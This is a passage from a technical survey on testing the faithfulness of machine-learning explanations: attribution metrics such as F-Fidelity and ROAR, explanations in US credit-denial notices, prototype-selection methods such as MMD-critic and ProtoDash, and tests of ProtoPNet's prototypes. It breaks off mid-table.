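For an image of 1,000 pixels, the test removes half of the attribution's top set at a time, up to a limit of 100 pixels. It removes 50 pixels from a top set of 100, but only 100 from a top set of 400. The limit keeps the inputs close to those the copy was trained on. A matching test removes low-ranked elements, which should do little harm.

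The training masks do not depend on any attribution, so the copy can't learn an attribution's pattern from them. One copy also works for every attribution method, which avoids the repeated training that makes ROAR so compute-intensive.

The additional training made a large difference for images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, masking a random 10% of pixels reduced a ResNet's accuracy from 73.23% to 41.81%, but the adapted copy's only from 73.10% to 72.97%. The training worked less well for a network that detects boiler faults from sensor readings, where masking 10% of the values reduced the original's accuracy from 82.22% to 57.92% and the copy's from 86.39% to 63.89%.

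Zheng and colleagues tested whether the metric ranks attributions correctly by using attributions whose order of quality they knew. They mixed increasing amounts of random noise into the output of an attribution method, which gave six versions from best to worst. They then removed the top-ranked pixels and checked whether each metric recovered this order. In the table, −1 means that the metric got the whole order right, and +1 means that it reversed the order. SmoothGrad-Squared averages squared gradients, and Grad-CAM produces smooth maps from a late layer of the network.

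| Attribution and data | Plain deletion | ROAR | Partial removal only | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM versions on CIFAR-100 in almost the reverse of the correct order, with the noisiest near the top. F-Fidelity was best or tied for best in every row. Much of its advantage seems to come from removing only a random part of the selected pixels, because an earlier metric that does this without additional training matched it in three of the four rows.

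For text, plain deletion recovered the order almost perfectly, and the additional training helped little. The models were also less sensitive to missing input. Masking 10% of the tokens reduced one sentiment classifier's accuracy only from 82.45% to 79.82%. Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest masking random parts of the input first and using F-Fidelity only if the model's accuracy drops a lot. This check is easy to run and would have revealed the problem with the ImageNet network immediately.

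The test with added noise shows only that a metric can distinguish a good attribution from a spoiled version of the same one, which is easier than comparing two different methods. The objection about testing a different model also still applies, though less strongly, because *F-Fidelity* scores the adapted copy. The copy starts from the original's parameters, so it should be much closer to the original than a network trained from scratch. But training on inputs with gaps may make it rely on features that the original ignores, even though the two networks have similar accuracy on intact photographs. Before trusting the result, a tester could at least measure how often the copy and the original agree on held-out inputs.

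### One model, three metrics and three winners

Even with perfectly natural inputs, the metrics would still disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega prove this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) with a four-feature model whose score is 20 when all four features are present. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They use each attribution's two highest-ranked features as the rationale for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and single deletions for infidelity.

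| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | First and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one metric, and any two metrics rank at least one pair of attributions in opposite order. The first attribution exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature but comes last on the other two metrics. The third and fourth features behave like the words "excellent" and "superb", in that removing either one alone barely changes the score, but removing both lowers it by 19.

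Shanklin and colleagues describe each metric as a combination of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each one, and how to aggregate the assessments. Comprehensiveness compares the original with only one altered input, the text without the rationale, and counts a drop in the model's score in the explanation's favour. Infidelity uses many random alterations, assesses each by the squared error of the predicted change, and takes the mean.

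They rewrite eight published metrics in this form, and changing one component can reverse a result. For instance, one metric counts both increases and decreases in the model's score after the top features are disturbed. If deleting a word makes the model more confident, an explanation does better on this metric for including the word, but worse on comprehensiveness. ROAR doesn't fit the scheme because it changes the model as well as the inputs.

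Other researchers have concluded from such conflicts that the metrics are too unreliable for practical use. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the metrics measure different things, because an attribution can be interpreted in several ways. It could mean that the prediction depends on the top features, that those features are enough for it, or that the score will change by certain amounts. Researchers can decide which of these to test only by considering what the explanation is for.

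This argument explains the disagreement in the four-feature example well, since every score there is exact. It is less convincing for the image experiments, where some of the disagreement came from network errors and masks that leaked information. Shanklin and colleagues accept that measurement errors also occur, and that some choices, such as what to put in place of a removed feature, could count as either.

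### Credit-denial notices in the United States

The choice of metric has practical consequences where the law requires an accurate explanation. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, applicants who are refused credit are entitled to the principal reasons. A lender that denies an incomplete application, for example, has 30 days to send a notice that either gives specific reasons or tells the applicant of the right to request them, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*.

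The official interpretation of Regulation B, which Shanklin and colleagues quote, requires the reasons a lender gives to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, but it does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The interpretation does not require any particular method of selecting reasons. For example, a lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants.

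Lenders that use AI must still give accurate reasons for their decisions, although the guidance has changed. In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said that this duty applies in full to lenders that use complex models, and that a lender may not rely on the bureau's sample checklist if the listed reasons don't accurately reflect the decision. The bureau withdrew the circulars in 2025 along with much other guidance. In April 2026 it removed from Regulation B the "effects test", which concerned practices that disadvantage a protected group without any intent to discriminate. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the notice requirements, the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, and the official interpretation they quote all remain in force.

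Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure first groups related features into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve, and uses a version of Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among the factors. It switches factors one by one from the reference's values to the applicant's, records how much each switch changes the score, and averages each factor's changes over all possible orders. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

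Shanklin and colleagues show that this selection is equivalent to maximising a particular faithfulness metric. To compute it, one replaces a random group of the applicant's factors with the reference's values, and records how much the predicted risk falls and what fraction of the factors named in the notice were in the group. The best notice is the one for which these two quantities correlate most strongly, given a particular weighting of the groups. The bank's procedure therefore includes a definition of "principal reasons" that someone has to justify.

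The reference profile is easier to choose. Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing the applicant with someone who narrowly qualified, because the notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them. The first example in the official interpretation makes the same comparison, which shows applicants where they fell short. The procedure allows such a reference, but the bank's researchers illustrated the procedure with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature. With a reference that strong, a factor could look like a principal reason for refusal even if the applicant's value was good enough for approval.

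Deciding how to treat factors that act together is harder. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments independently add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the joint effect equally, assigning 2 each to history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either history or credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors.

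Suppose the model approves applicants who score at most 6 points above the reference, and this applicant scores 9.5 points above it. If the recorded credit use is wrong, correcting it would bring the score down to 5.5 points above the reference and lead to approval, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check that entry. Correcting only the missed payments would leave the score 6.5 points above the reference, and the model would refuse the applicant again.

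Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail when a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one factor would then change nothing, so both would score zero, just as "excellent" and "superb" do when a tester deletes them one at a time. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law's purposes count against relying on the bank's ranking without further justification, but they do not propose a replacement rule, and they leave the justification of the assessment rule and the aggregation to future work.

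The procedure may also create unnatural inputs, because mixing an applicant's values with those of a reference profile can describe people who could not exist, such as someone with a very short credit history and a long record of repaid loans. The model's scores for these combinations affect which reasons appear in the notice. The bank's researchers group related features into one factor, which avoids impossible combinations within a group but not between groups.

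## MMD-critic and ProtoDash, which choose representative examples

Prototype selection methods explain by choosing a few real examples, such as loan applications or photographs, to represent thousands of others. As with a heatmap, the tester has to decide what these examples imply about a new case. Testers usually assume that a new case belongs to the same class as the prototype it most resembles.

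Suppose a dataset contains the numbers 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12. The first three are in the class "low" and the other three are in the class "high". A reader has time to look at only two of the six numbers.

### How the methods choose

Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, draw a ball of fixed radius around each prototype. The prototypes of a class should cover as many training examples of that class as possible and as few of other classes, and there should not be many of them. Finding the best set is a version of the set cover problem, which takes too long to solve exactly on large datasets. Bien and Tibshirani therefore prefer a greedy method, which adds one prototype at a time and always takes the candidate with the largest gain:

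gain = newly covered examples of its class − covered examples of other classes − λ

The penalty λ is usually 1/n for n training examples, so it only breaks ties. The method stops when no candidate has a positive gain. With a radius of 1.5, a prototype at 1 covers all three low numbers and gains 3 − 0 − 1/6, or 2.83, while one at 0 covers only two of them. The method picks 1 and 11, then stops. With a radius of 0.5, each number covers only itself, so the method keeps all six.

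MMD-critic, which Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) introduced in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, can work without class labels. It compares the prototypes with the whole dataset using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This requires a kernel k(x, y), a function that scores how similar two examples are. For n examples x and m prototypes z:

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/(nm)) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

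Each sum runs over all pairs. MMD² falls when the prototypes resemble many examples and rises when they resemble one another, which discourages redundant choices. MMD-critic chooses prototypes greedily, adding at each step the example that gives the lowest MMD².

With the kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2), the similarity between two numbers is 1 if they are identical, 0.61 if they differ by 1, and 0.14 if they differ by 2. The similarity between a low and a high number is practically zero.

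| Step | Candidate | MMD² |
|---|---|---|
| First prototype | 1 or 11 | 0.579 |
| First prototype | 0, 2, 10 or 12 | 0.736 |
| Second, after choosing 1 | 11 | 0.079 |
| Second, after choosing 1 | 10 or 12 | 0.157 |
| Second, after choosing 1 | 0 or 2 | 0.461 |

The method picks 1 and 11, the middle of each group.

MMD-critic also selects criticisms, examples that the prototypes represent badly. It finds them with the witness function, which compares how densely the data and the prototypes surround a point:

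witness(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ k(x, zⱼ)

Criticisms are the examples where the witness function is furthest from zero, and an extra term favours criticisms that differ from one another. If the dataset also contained the number 6, the prototypes would still be 1 and 11. The witness function would be about 0.14 at 6 and −0.05 at the other remaining numbers, so 6 would be the first criticism. Among photographs of two dog breeds, the criticisms Kim and colleagues found included dogs in costumes and a black-and-white picture.

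ProtoDash, which Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017) introduced in *ProtoDash*, gives each prototype a weight instead of counting them all equally. The weights cannot be negative, so a reader can take them as a measure of importance. The next prototype is the candidate y with the largest value of

(1/n) Σ k(xᵢ, y) − Σ wⱼ k(zⱼ, y)

This is the witness function with learned weights, so ProtoDash adds the candidate that the current prototypes most underrepresent, then recalculates all the weights. In the example, it picks 1 and 11 and gives each a weight of 0.37 (the weights need not add up to 1). If every high number occurred twice, the weights would be 0.25 and 0.49, and a reader could tell that the high group is twice as large. ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another.

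Gurumoorthy, Jawanpuria and Mishra (2021), in *SPOT*, replace MMD with optimal transport, which measures the difference between two sets of points by the cheapest way to move one onto the other. Because SPOT is free to choose the prototypes' weights, the cheapest plan assigns every example to its most similar prototype, and a prototype's weight is the share of examples assigned to it. The score of a set P is

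f(P) = Σ qⱼ × max over i in P of (β − distance(i, j))

where qⱼ is the weight of example j, usually 1/n, and β is a constant larger than any distance. When the prototypes come from the dataset they represent, this is the objective of k-medoids, a standard clustering method.

On the six numbers, the greedy version of SPOT does slightly worse than MMD-critic. With ordinary distance, the best single prototype is 2 or 10, because these lie nearest the middle of the dataset. If it chooses 2, it then adds 11, and the average distance from a number to its prototype is 0.83, compared with 0.67 for 1 and 11.

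### What the guarantees promise

Greedy methods can miss the best set of prototypes, so researchers use submodularity to bound how far the greedy score falls below the best one. A score is submodular if adding a given example helps less the more prototypes there already are. If the score also never falls when an example is added, and is zero for an empty set, the greedy method reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. In slides on the MMD-critic paper, Gao (2017) adds that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP.

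SPOT's score has these properties for any choice of distance. In the example, with β = 13, the greedy pair scores 12.17 and the best pair 12.33. The guarantee is much weaker and ensures a score of only 7.8. The number 2 alone scores 8.0, even though every high number is at least eight away from it.

The guarantee for MMD-critic depends on strict conditions. Jitkrittum (2017) lists them in a journal-club presentation of the paper and asks what happens when n, the number of examples, is very large. One condition limits the similarity of any two different examples to 1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3) of an example's similarity to itself. For six numbers, that limit is 1/273, far below the 0.61 between neighbours in the example. For 7,291 images, it is about one part in 388 billion. A kernel that met this condition would treat all the images as practically unrelated, so no image would be more typical than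 another. MMD-critic may still choose well with the kernels people would want to use, as it does in the example, but the theorem doesn't cover those kernels.

ProtoDash works with any symmetric positive definite kernel, but its score is only weakly submodular. The guaranteed share of the best score is

1 − exp(−3cγ / (4C))

where γ measures how close the score is to being submodular, and c and C are lower and upper limits on its curvature. If γ and c/C are both 0.5, the guaranteed share is 17%. In practice, ProtoDash performed almost as well as a slower greedy version with a better guarantee.

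A method without such a guarantee can also do better. In *Comparative Document Summarisation via Classification*, crowdworkers sorted news articles using a few example articles as a guide. When an MMD method chose the examples by gradient-based optimisation, the crowdworkers were on average 7% more accurate than with any alternative.

All these guarantees compare the chosen set with the best set for the data used in the selection. They do not establish whether the prototypes also represent new cases, which researchers usually check with a classification test.

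### The nearest-prototype test

The tester gives each prototype its true class label, assigns every test case the label of its nearest prototype, and reports how often the assigned label is wrong. Bien and Tibshirani ran the test on handwritten digits from US postcodes, with 7,291 training images and 2,007 test images. Their lowest error was 2.49%, with 3,372 prototypes. Using every training image as a prototype gave 3.09%, so selecting prototypes reduced the mistakes from 62 to 50.

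They found this minimum by comparing many radii on the test images, which they acknowledge makes it a biased estimate. But the error was similar to that of the full training set over a wide range of radii, so the method doesn't depend on finding exactly the right radius.

A bigger problem for readers is that 3,372 images are almost half of the training set. After the first 458, each added prototype covered only itself. The error still kept falling as Bien and Tibshirani lowered the penalty for adding prototypes, so minimising it may produce more examples than a person could look at.

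The composition of the set is more informative than its error rate. The method kept 493 of the 1,194 zeros but only 7 of the 1,005 ones, because people write ones in much the same way. The first prototype, a one, covered 986 of the ones and wrongly covered four other digits.

Kim and colleagues used the same digits and found that MMD-critic had similar or lower error than set cover and k-medoids. Its error fell especially fast over the first few prototypes, which matters most for a reader who will look at only a few.

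The tests of ProtoDash and SPOT are less independent. In *ProtoDash*, the method chose 200 prototypes from 1,500 images of digits to represent a test set of about 5,400 other images. Some test sets contained all digits equally, and in others one digit made up 30 to 100% of the images. ProtoDash was slightly worse than k-medoids on the balanced sets and much better on the most skewed ones. It chose the prototypes using the test images, though not their labels, so those images were not held-out data.

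ProtoDash's access to the test images explains much of its advantage. When the test set contained only sevens, ProtoDash chose almost only sevens. Any method that labelled every image a seven would score 100% on that set. In the main comparison, MMD-critic and k-medoids chose their prototypes without using the test images.

In another experiment, ProtoDash selected about 1.5 million of a retailer's regular customers who resembled members of its loyalty programme. A model trained on these customers and the members predicted spending better than one trained on all customers. This is a good way to choose training data, but 1.5 million prototypes are too many for a person to read. The researchers also showed the 100 prototypes with the largest weights to the retailer's experts, who reported that 83 of these customers had since joined the programme. That number is hard to judge without knowing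 what share of similar customers joined.

SPOT's test also used the target images to choose the prototypes. The images were photographs of objects from four sources, including an online shop and a webcam. SPOT chose prototypes from one source to classify images from another, the target. Its average accuracy over the 12 pairings was 86.3%, compared with 73.0% for MMD-critic and 72.1% for ProtoDash.

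Part of the gap arises because SPOT shifts the prototypes' features towards the target images before classifying them. When Gurumoorthy and colleagues added this step to the other methods, MMD-critic reached 77.4% and ProtoDash 75.2%, but SPOT was still about nine points ahead. However, a shifted prototype no longer corresponds to an actual photograph, so the accuracy isn't quite that of the examples a reader would see. SPOT also had the highest accuracy on digits and on ImageNet photographs without any change of source, and it took 55 seconds on ImageNet, compared with 711 for MMD-critic and 911 for ProtoDash.

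### The pilot study of MMD-critic

Kim and colleagues also tested whether prototypes and criticisms help people classify images. In each question, participants saw six groups of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and chose which group a new photograph belonged to. They saw either all the images of each group, a random selection, prototypes, or prototypes with criticisms. The last three conditions used the same number of images.

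| Examples shown | Correct answers | Standard deviation | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 56% | 33% | 1.86 |
| Random selection | 55% | 38% | 1.31 |
| Prototypes | 75% | 41% | 1.04 |
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 20% | 1.37 |

Guessing would give about 17% accuracy. People did no better with all the images than with a random selection, and well-chosen examples seem to have helped both accuracy and speed. But the paper describes only four participants, and Kim and colleagues' slides list three. Such a small study can't establish that criticisms add anything to prototypes. Kim and colleagues call it preliminary and said they planned a larger one.

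"Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!" defines a method as interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. This definition resembles simulatability, but the paper's user study scored answers against each animal's actual group. Someone could therefore answer every question correctly by learning to tell foxes apart, without necessarily learning how any classifier does it.

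### Summarising data and explaining a model

The nearest-prototype tests have the same limitation, because they also compare the prototypes with true labels. This tests how well the prototypes summarise the data, but testing fidelity requires comparing the prototypes with the explained model's outputs.

Suppose the true boundary between low and high numbers is 6, but the explained model's boundary is 4. If each number gets the label of the nearest prototype, the prototypes 1 and 11 also give a boundary of 6. The new number 5 is nearer to 1, so the prototypes predict "low". This matches the true label but not the model's output, which is "high".

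If the held-out numbers were spread evenly from 0 to 12, the prototypes would be 100% accurate but have a fidelity of 83%, because their predictions differ from the model's everywhere between 4 and 6. If all the held-out numbers came from the two original groups, both scores would be 100%, so ordinary test data would not reveal the difference. The same is true of the bank that uses income in a town where income and postcode are correlated.

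A tester can measure fidelity with little extra work by running the model on the prototypes and the held-out cases, then counting how often a held-out case gets the same output as its nearest prototype. The prototypes, labelled with the model's outputs, act as a surrogate that the tester can score in the same way as TREPAN's trees.

New labels alone don't fix the example, since the model also labels 1 low and 11 high. Choosing other prototypes helps only a little. The numbers 0 and 10 match the model most closely of all the pairs with one low and one high number, and they imply a boundary at 5.

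With an ordinary kernel, MMD-critic never runs the model. If a bank replaced its lending model with a different one, MMD-critic would select the same applicants, so the selection can't contain information about how the two models differ.

High accuracy puts a lower limit on fidelity. If a classifier misclassifies 3% of the postcode digits, Bien and Tibshirani's best set, which misclassifies 2.49%, must agree with it on at least 94.5% of the images. But this limit does not guarantee any agreement on the 3% that the classifier gets wrong, which are often the images that most need an explanation.

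These objections don't apply to summarising data. Bien and Tibshirani say their main aim is to help specialists make sense of a dataset, and they use classification error as a convenient check. The talk on MMD-critic begins with someone who receives a billion images and wants to know what they are like, and for that person the true classes are the right comparison. But it would be a mistake to cite the same accuracy as evidence that the prototypes explain a model.

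### Prototypes based on the model's own similarity

One way to bring the model into the selection is to let it decide which examples are similar. Tan, Hooker and Wells (2016) do this for random forests in *Tree Space Prototypes*:

proximity(i, j) = share of the trees in which examples i and j reach the same leaf

Two applicants with very different incomes can have a proximity of 1 if the forest never uses the difference, even though they would be far apart by an ordinary distance measure.

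For a class with m examples, the method looks for a member whose m nearest neighbours mostly belong to that class and whose more distant neighbours mostly don't. If some members of the class are too far from this prototype, the method splits the class into two groups and repeats the search in each.

Tan and colleagues used 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for the nearest-prototype test. The table gives the accuracy for three datasets, with the number of prototypes in brackets. The last column shows their method with a similarity threshold of 0.1.

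| Data | k-medoids | Set cover, ordinary distance | Set cover, forest proximity | Tree-space prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 0.90 (9) | 0.83 (8) | 0.97 (26) | 0.93 (6) |
| Diabetes | 0.75 (6) | 0.76 (461) | 0.75 (456) | 0.70 (8) |
| Types of glass | 0.56 (18) | 0.67 (27) | 0.70 (119) | 0.47 (18) |

The tree-space method did well on the flowers with few prototypes, but the test set had only 30 flowers, so scores of 0.93 and 0.90 differ by one flower. On diabetes, set cover with ordinary distance kept all 461 training examples, so it did not reduce the data. The tree-space prototypes did badly on glass, which Tan and colleagues say needs further investigation.

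These scores again use true labels, so the low score on glass could mean that the prototypes represent the forest badly, or that they represent it well and the forest is often wrong. The second explanation seems less likely, because 119 prototypes scored 0.70 using the same forest's proximities. Comparing the prototypes' predictions with the forest's would show which explanation is right.

Proximity also doesn't guarantee fidelity. Two examples that share a leaf in 60% of the trees can still get different predictions from the forest, because the other 40% of the trees may vote differently on them. Taking the similarity measure from the model is a reason to expect better fidelity, but one would have to check whether the resulting prototypes match the model's predictions more often than prototypes chosen with ordinary distance.

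The talk on MMD-critic suggested evaluating models with kernels that depend on the model, such as the Fisher kernel. This kernel treats two examples as similar if they would move the model's parameters in similar directions during training. Khanna, Kim and colleagues (2018) took up the idea in *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* to find which training examples are most responsible for a given set of predictions. To test such a selection, one could remove the selected examples, retrain the model and check whether those predictions change more than they do after removing random examples. This is more direct than the nearest-prototype test, which doesn't fit the question well. Retraining is less of a problem here than in ROAR, because the claim is about the effect of training.

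*Expanding Data-Agnostic Pivotal Instances Selection Models with Proximity Trees and Ensemble Learning* (Cascione, Setzu and colleagues, 2026) presents PivotTree, a decision tree that makes the selected examples part of the model. It tests how similar a new case is to chosen training examples, called pivots. On the iris data, the tree predicts "versicolor" if a flower's similarity to one pivot exceeds 0.89. Otherwise, it predicts "virginica" if the similarity to another pivot exceeds 0.85, and "setosa" if not. A variant compares only which of two pivots is closer to the new case, which is easier to follow because the reader doesn't have to interpret a threshold.

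Cascione and colleagues tested how well PivotTree predicts true labels on 45 datasets: 20 tabular, 10 time series, 9 image and 6 text. They report that it outperformed other ways of selecting examples and was competitive with leading interpretable models while using few pivots.

When PivotTree makes the predictions, its pivots and thresholds reproduce them exactly, so there is no separate model for the explanation to misrepresent. ProtoPNet, a network that classifies by comparing inputs with learned prototypes, also builds the examples into the model. But for images, PivotTree measures similarity using features from a separate neural network, taken just before its final layer. A reader can see which pivot is closest, but not why. Scoring the tree against the network's predictions on the test images, which are easy to obtain, would show how well the pivots explain the network.

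## ProtoPNet, a network that classifies by comparison with prototypes

ProtoPNet (short for prototypical part network) compares an image with examples as part of classifying it, whereas MMD-critic and ProtoDash choose whole examples without running the explained model. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) designed ProtoPNet for difficult image classification tasks. Its prototypes are parts of training images, such as a bird's head, and it learns them from images labeled only by class.

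### How ProtoPNet classifies an image

Given a photograph of a bird, ProtoPNet works as follows:

1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid of vectors, for example 7 by 7. Each vector describes one patch.
2. The next layer compares every vector with every prototype. A prototype is a vector of the same length and belongs to one class.
3. For each prototype, the network keeps only the similarity of the best-matching patch.
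4. The last layer multiplies these similarities by learned weights and adds them up for each class. The class with the highest total is the prediction.

The similarity depends on the distance d between the two vectors:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a tiny constant that keeps the result finite when d is zero. A squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of 2.40, while 1 gives 0.69 and 4 gives 0.22.

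At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. Suppose there are two species, cardinal and tanager, with two prototypes each. The best matches for the cardinal prototypes have similarities of 2.40 and 0.69, and the best matches for the tanager prototypes both have 0.22. With the starting weights, the cardinal scores 3.09 − 0.5 × 0.44 = 2.87 and the tanager scores 0.44 − 0.5 × 3.09, or about −1.10.

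Training moves at least one patch of each image close to a prototype of the right class and keeps all its patches far from the prototypes of other classes. The resulting prototypes are vectors that may not match any real patch exactly. ProtoPNet therefore replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest training patch from its class, a step called projection, and then readjusts the weights of the last layer. Each prototype now corresponds to a real training patch, so the explanation of a prediction can show that patch next to the region of the new photograph that resembles it.

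### The case for a built-in explanation

Like PivotTree, ProtoPNet makes the predictions itself, so there is no imitation of another model to check. The weighted similarities in the explanation are the numbers that the network adds up. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) state in *From Confusion to Clarity* that a built-in prototype explanation is equivalent to the model and therefore describes the model's reasoning completely.

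Chen and colleagues add that the network reasons in a way qualitatively similar to how ornithologists and physicians explain their judgements, and report that it is about as accurate as the same kind of network without prototypes. Later comparisons are less favourable. In *OPAL*, Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) list accuracies of 79.2% for ProtoPNet and 84.2% for an ordinary network on bird species, and 80.9% and 91.0% respectively on cat and dog breeds.

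The argument about imitation holds for the sum. But readers see only a few pairs of image patches, without the vectors and rarely with the whole sum. Those pairs can mislead them about the network even though the arithmetic is exact.

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) trained ProtoPNet and two successors on four image data sets. Their results show how much an explanation can omit if it displays only a few prototypes. On 200 bird species, ProtoPNet had 2,000 prototypes, and 99.3% of the weights in its last layer were practically zero, which leaves about 14 prototypes per species. A display of the top five would omit most of the terms in a species' score, though perhaps not the largest. On a task with 49 visible attributes of animals, such as stripes, only 18% of the weights were practically zero, so each attribute depended on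 about 400 of the 490 prototypes. Nearly half of the remaining weights were negative, meaning that a match counted against the attribute.

These networks were 5 to 10% less accurate on birds and cars than in the original reports, partly because Schlinge and colleagues halved the length of the prototype vectors. Some of the complexity may come from that training setup.

### Similarity that a viewer cannot see

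A viewer who sees two red heads side by side will probably assume that the network matched them for their colour or shape. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this kind of assumption in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021). According to Schlinge and colleagues, they found that ProtoPNet struggles with compression artefacts and with adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to mislead a network. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021) also lists noise and JPEG compression as things that can corrupt the similarity scores. A photograph and its lightly compressed copy look the same to a person, so if their similarity to a prototype differs, the network must be using something the person doesn't see. Hoffmann and colleagues meant their findings as a warning about such networks and did not reject them.

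Schlinge and colleagues built a broader version of this test. They slightly changed the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of each test image, and added noise, compression and blur, all at once. Then they measured how much the similarities and the best-matching locations changed. ProtoPNet was more sensitive on a simple task with ten animal classes than on birds or cars, which suggests that it learns cruder features when those are enough. The most robust network was PIP-Net, a successor whose training rewards it for assigning two altered views of the same patch to the same prototype. This training targets almost exactly what the test measures, although PIP-Net also did best on several other metrics.

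*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) responds to the problem by adding an explanation of why the network rates a patch and a prototype as similar. This may help a reader, but the added explanation is not part of the network's computation, so it needs testing like any other explanation.

### Whether the highlighted region drives the match

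To show where a prototype matched, the original ProtoPNet stretches the grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and highlights the strongest area. This assumes that each vector in a 7 by 7 grid describes only its own forty-ninth of the image. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Prototype Learning*, a survey of medical imaging, that each vector in a deep network draws on a large area that overlaps with those of its neighbours. The match may therefore depend on pixels outside the highlighted area.

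One can check this by changing only the pixels outside the box. If the box contains everything that matters, the similarity s should hardly move:

relative change = |s(original) − s(altered)| / s(original)

Schlinge and colleagues did this with slight random noise on the bird images. They used a heatmap method that traces the similarity back through the network, which should be more precise than stretching the grid. The results were still mixed, and they conclude that ProtoPNet's prototypes are influenced by wider regions than the heatmaps capture.

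Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, ran a more severe test on vision transformers, networks that exchange information between all patches of an image. They trained each classifier normally, then made it compute the features of each highlighted region from only that region's patches. The table shows accuracy on test images of birds. SOP is a useful control because it already processes groups of features separately.

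| Network | Whole image | Regions in isolation | In isolation, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet on a transformer | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues' network | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% |
| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% |

Part of the drop comes from unfamiliar inputs, since these networks had never processed a region alone. The deletion tests of heatmaps have the same problem. Retraining the last layers recovers about 12 of ProtoPNet's 40 lost points. Most of the remaining loss probably occurs because the network had used information from elsewhere in the image. Using it can be reasonable, since a beak may be easier to identify next to a head, but the explanation attributes all of the evidence to the highlighted region.

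Tomczyk and colleagues also measured the effect in pixels. Let e be the evidence that the network credits to a region:

conflation = Σ |e(region alone) − e(whole image)| / Σ |e(whole image)|

retained evidence = Σ |e(image without the region)| / Σ |e(whole image)|

If a region's evidence is 2.0 in the whole image, 1.0 when the region is shown alone and 1.7 when it is painted over, conflation is 50% and retained evidence is 85%. ProtoPNet averaged 49.0% conflation and 83.7% retained evidence.

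High retained evidence does not prove leakage, because a score with a large constant component would hardly fall no matter what was removed. ProtoViT's score may have such a component, since it kept 82.5% of its evidence when the region was removed and its evidence changed by only 9.8% when everything else was removed. A constant component can't explain ProtoPNet's conflation of 49.0%.

The researchers' own network, IsoPartFormer, computes each part in isolation and has a conflation of zero. The contributions it assigns to its parts predict the effect of removing them with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.17 for ProtoPNet. The comparison favours IsoPartFormer somewhat, because its training prepares it for missing surroundings. Preventing leakage alone is also not enough to make the contributions predictive, since SOP had a conflation of only 1.7% but a correlation of 0.04.

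The original ProtoPNet uses a convolutional network, which mixes information more gradually than a transformer. The same test would probably show a smaller drop for this network, but some drop is still likely because of the overlap that Le and colleagues describe.

### Consistency and stability

A prototype is also hard to interpret if it matches a beak in one photograph and a wing in the next. Qihan Huang and colleagues proposed two scores for this in 2023. Both need images in which people have marked the parts of the object, such as CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Consistency measures whether a prototype falls on the same marked part across test images of its class. Stability measures whether it stays on that part when the tester adds random noise.

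Carretero and colleagues compared seven networks on these scores, taking the figures for older ones from earlier papers where they could. Their own network, OPAL, gives each class a fixed set of perpendicular directions instead of learning its prototypes, and makes the prototypes compete for every patch.

| Network | Consistency | Stability |
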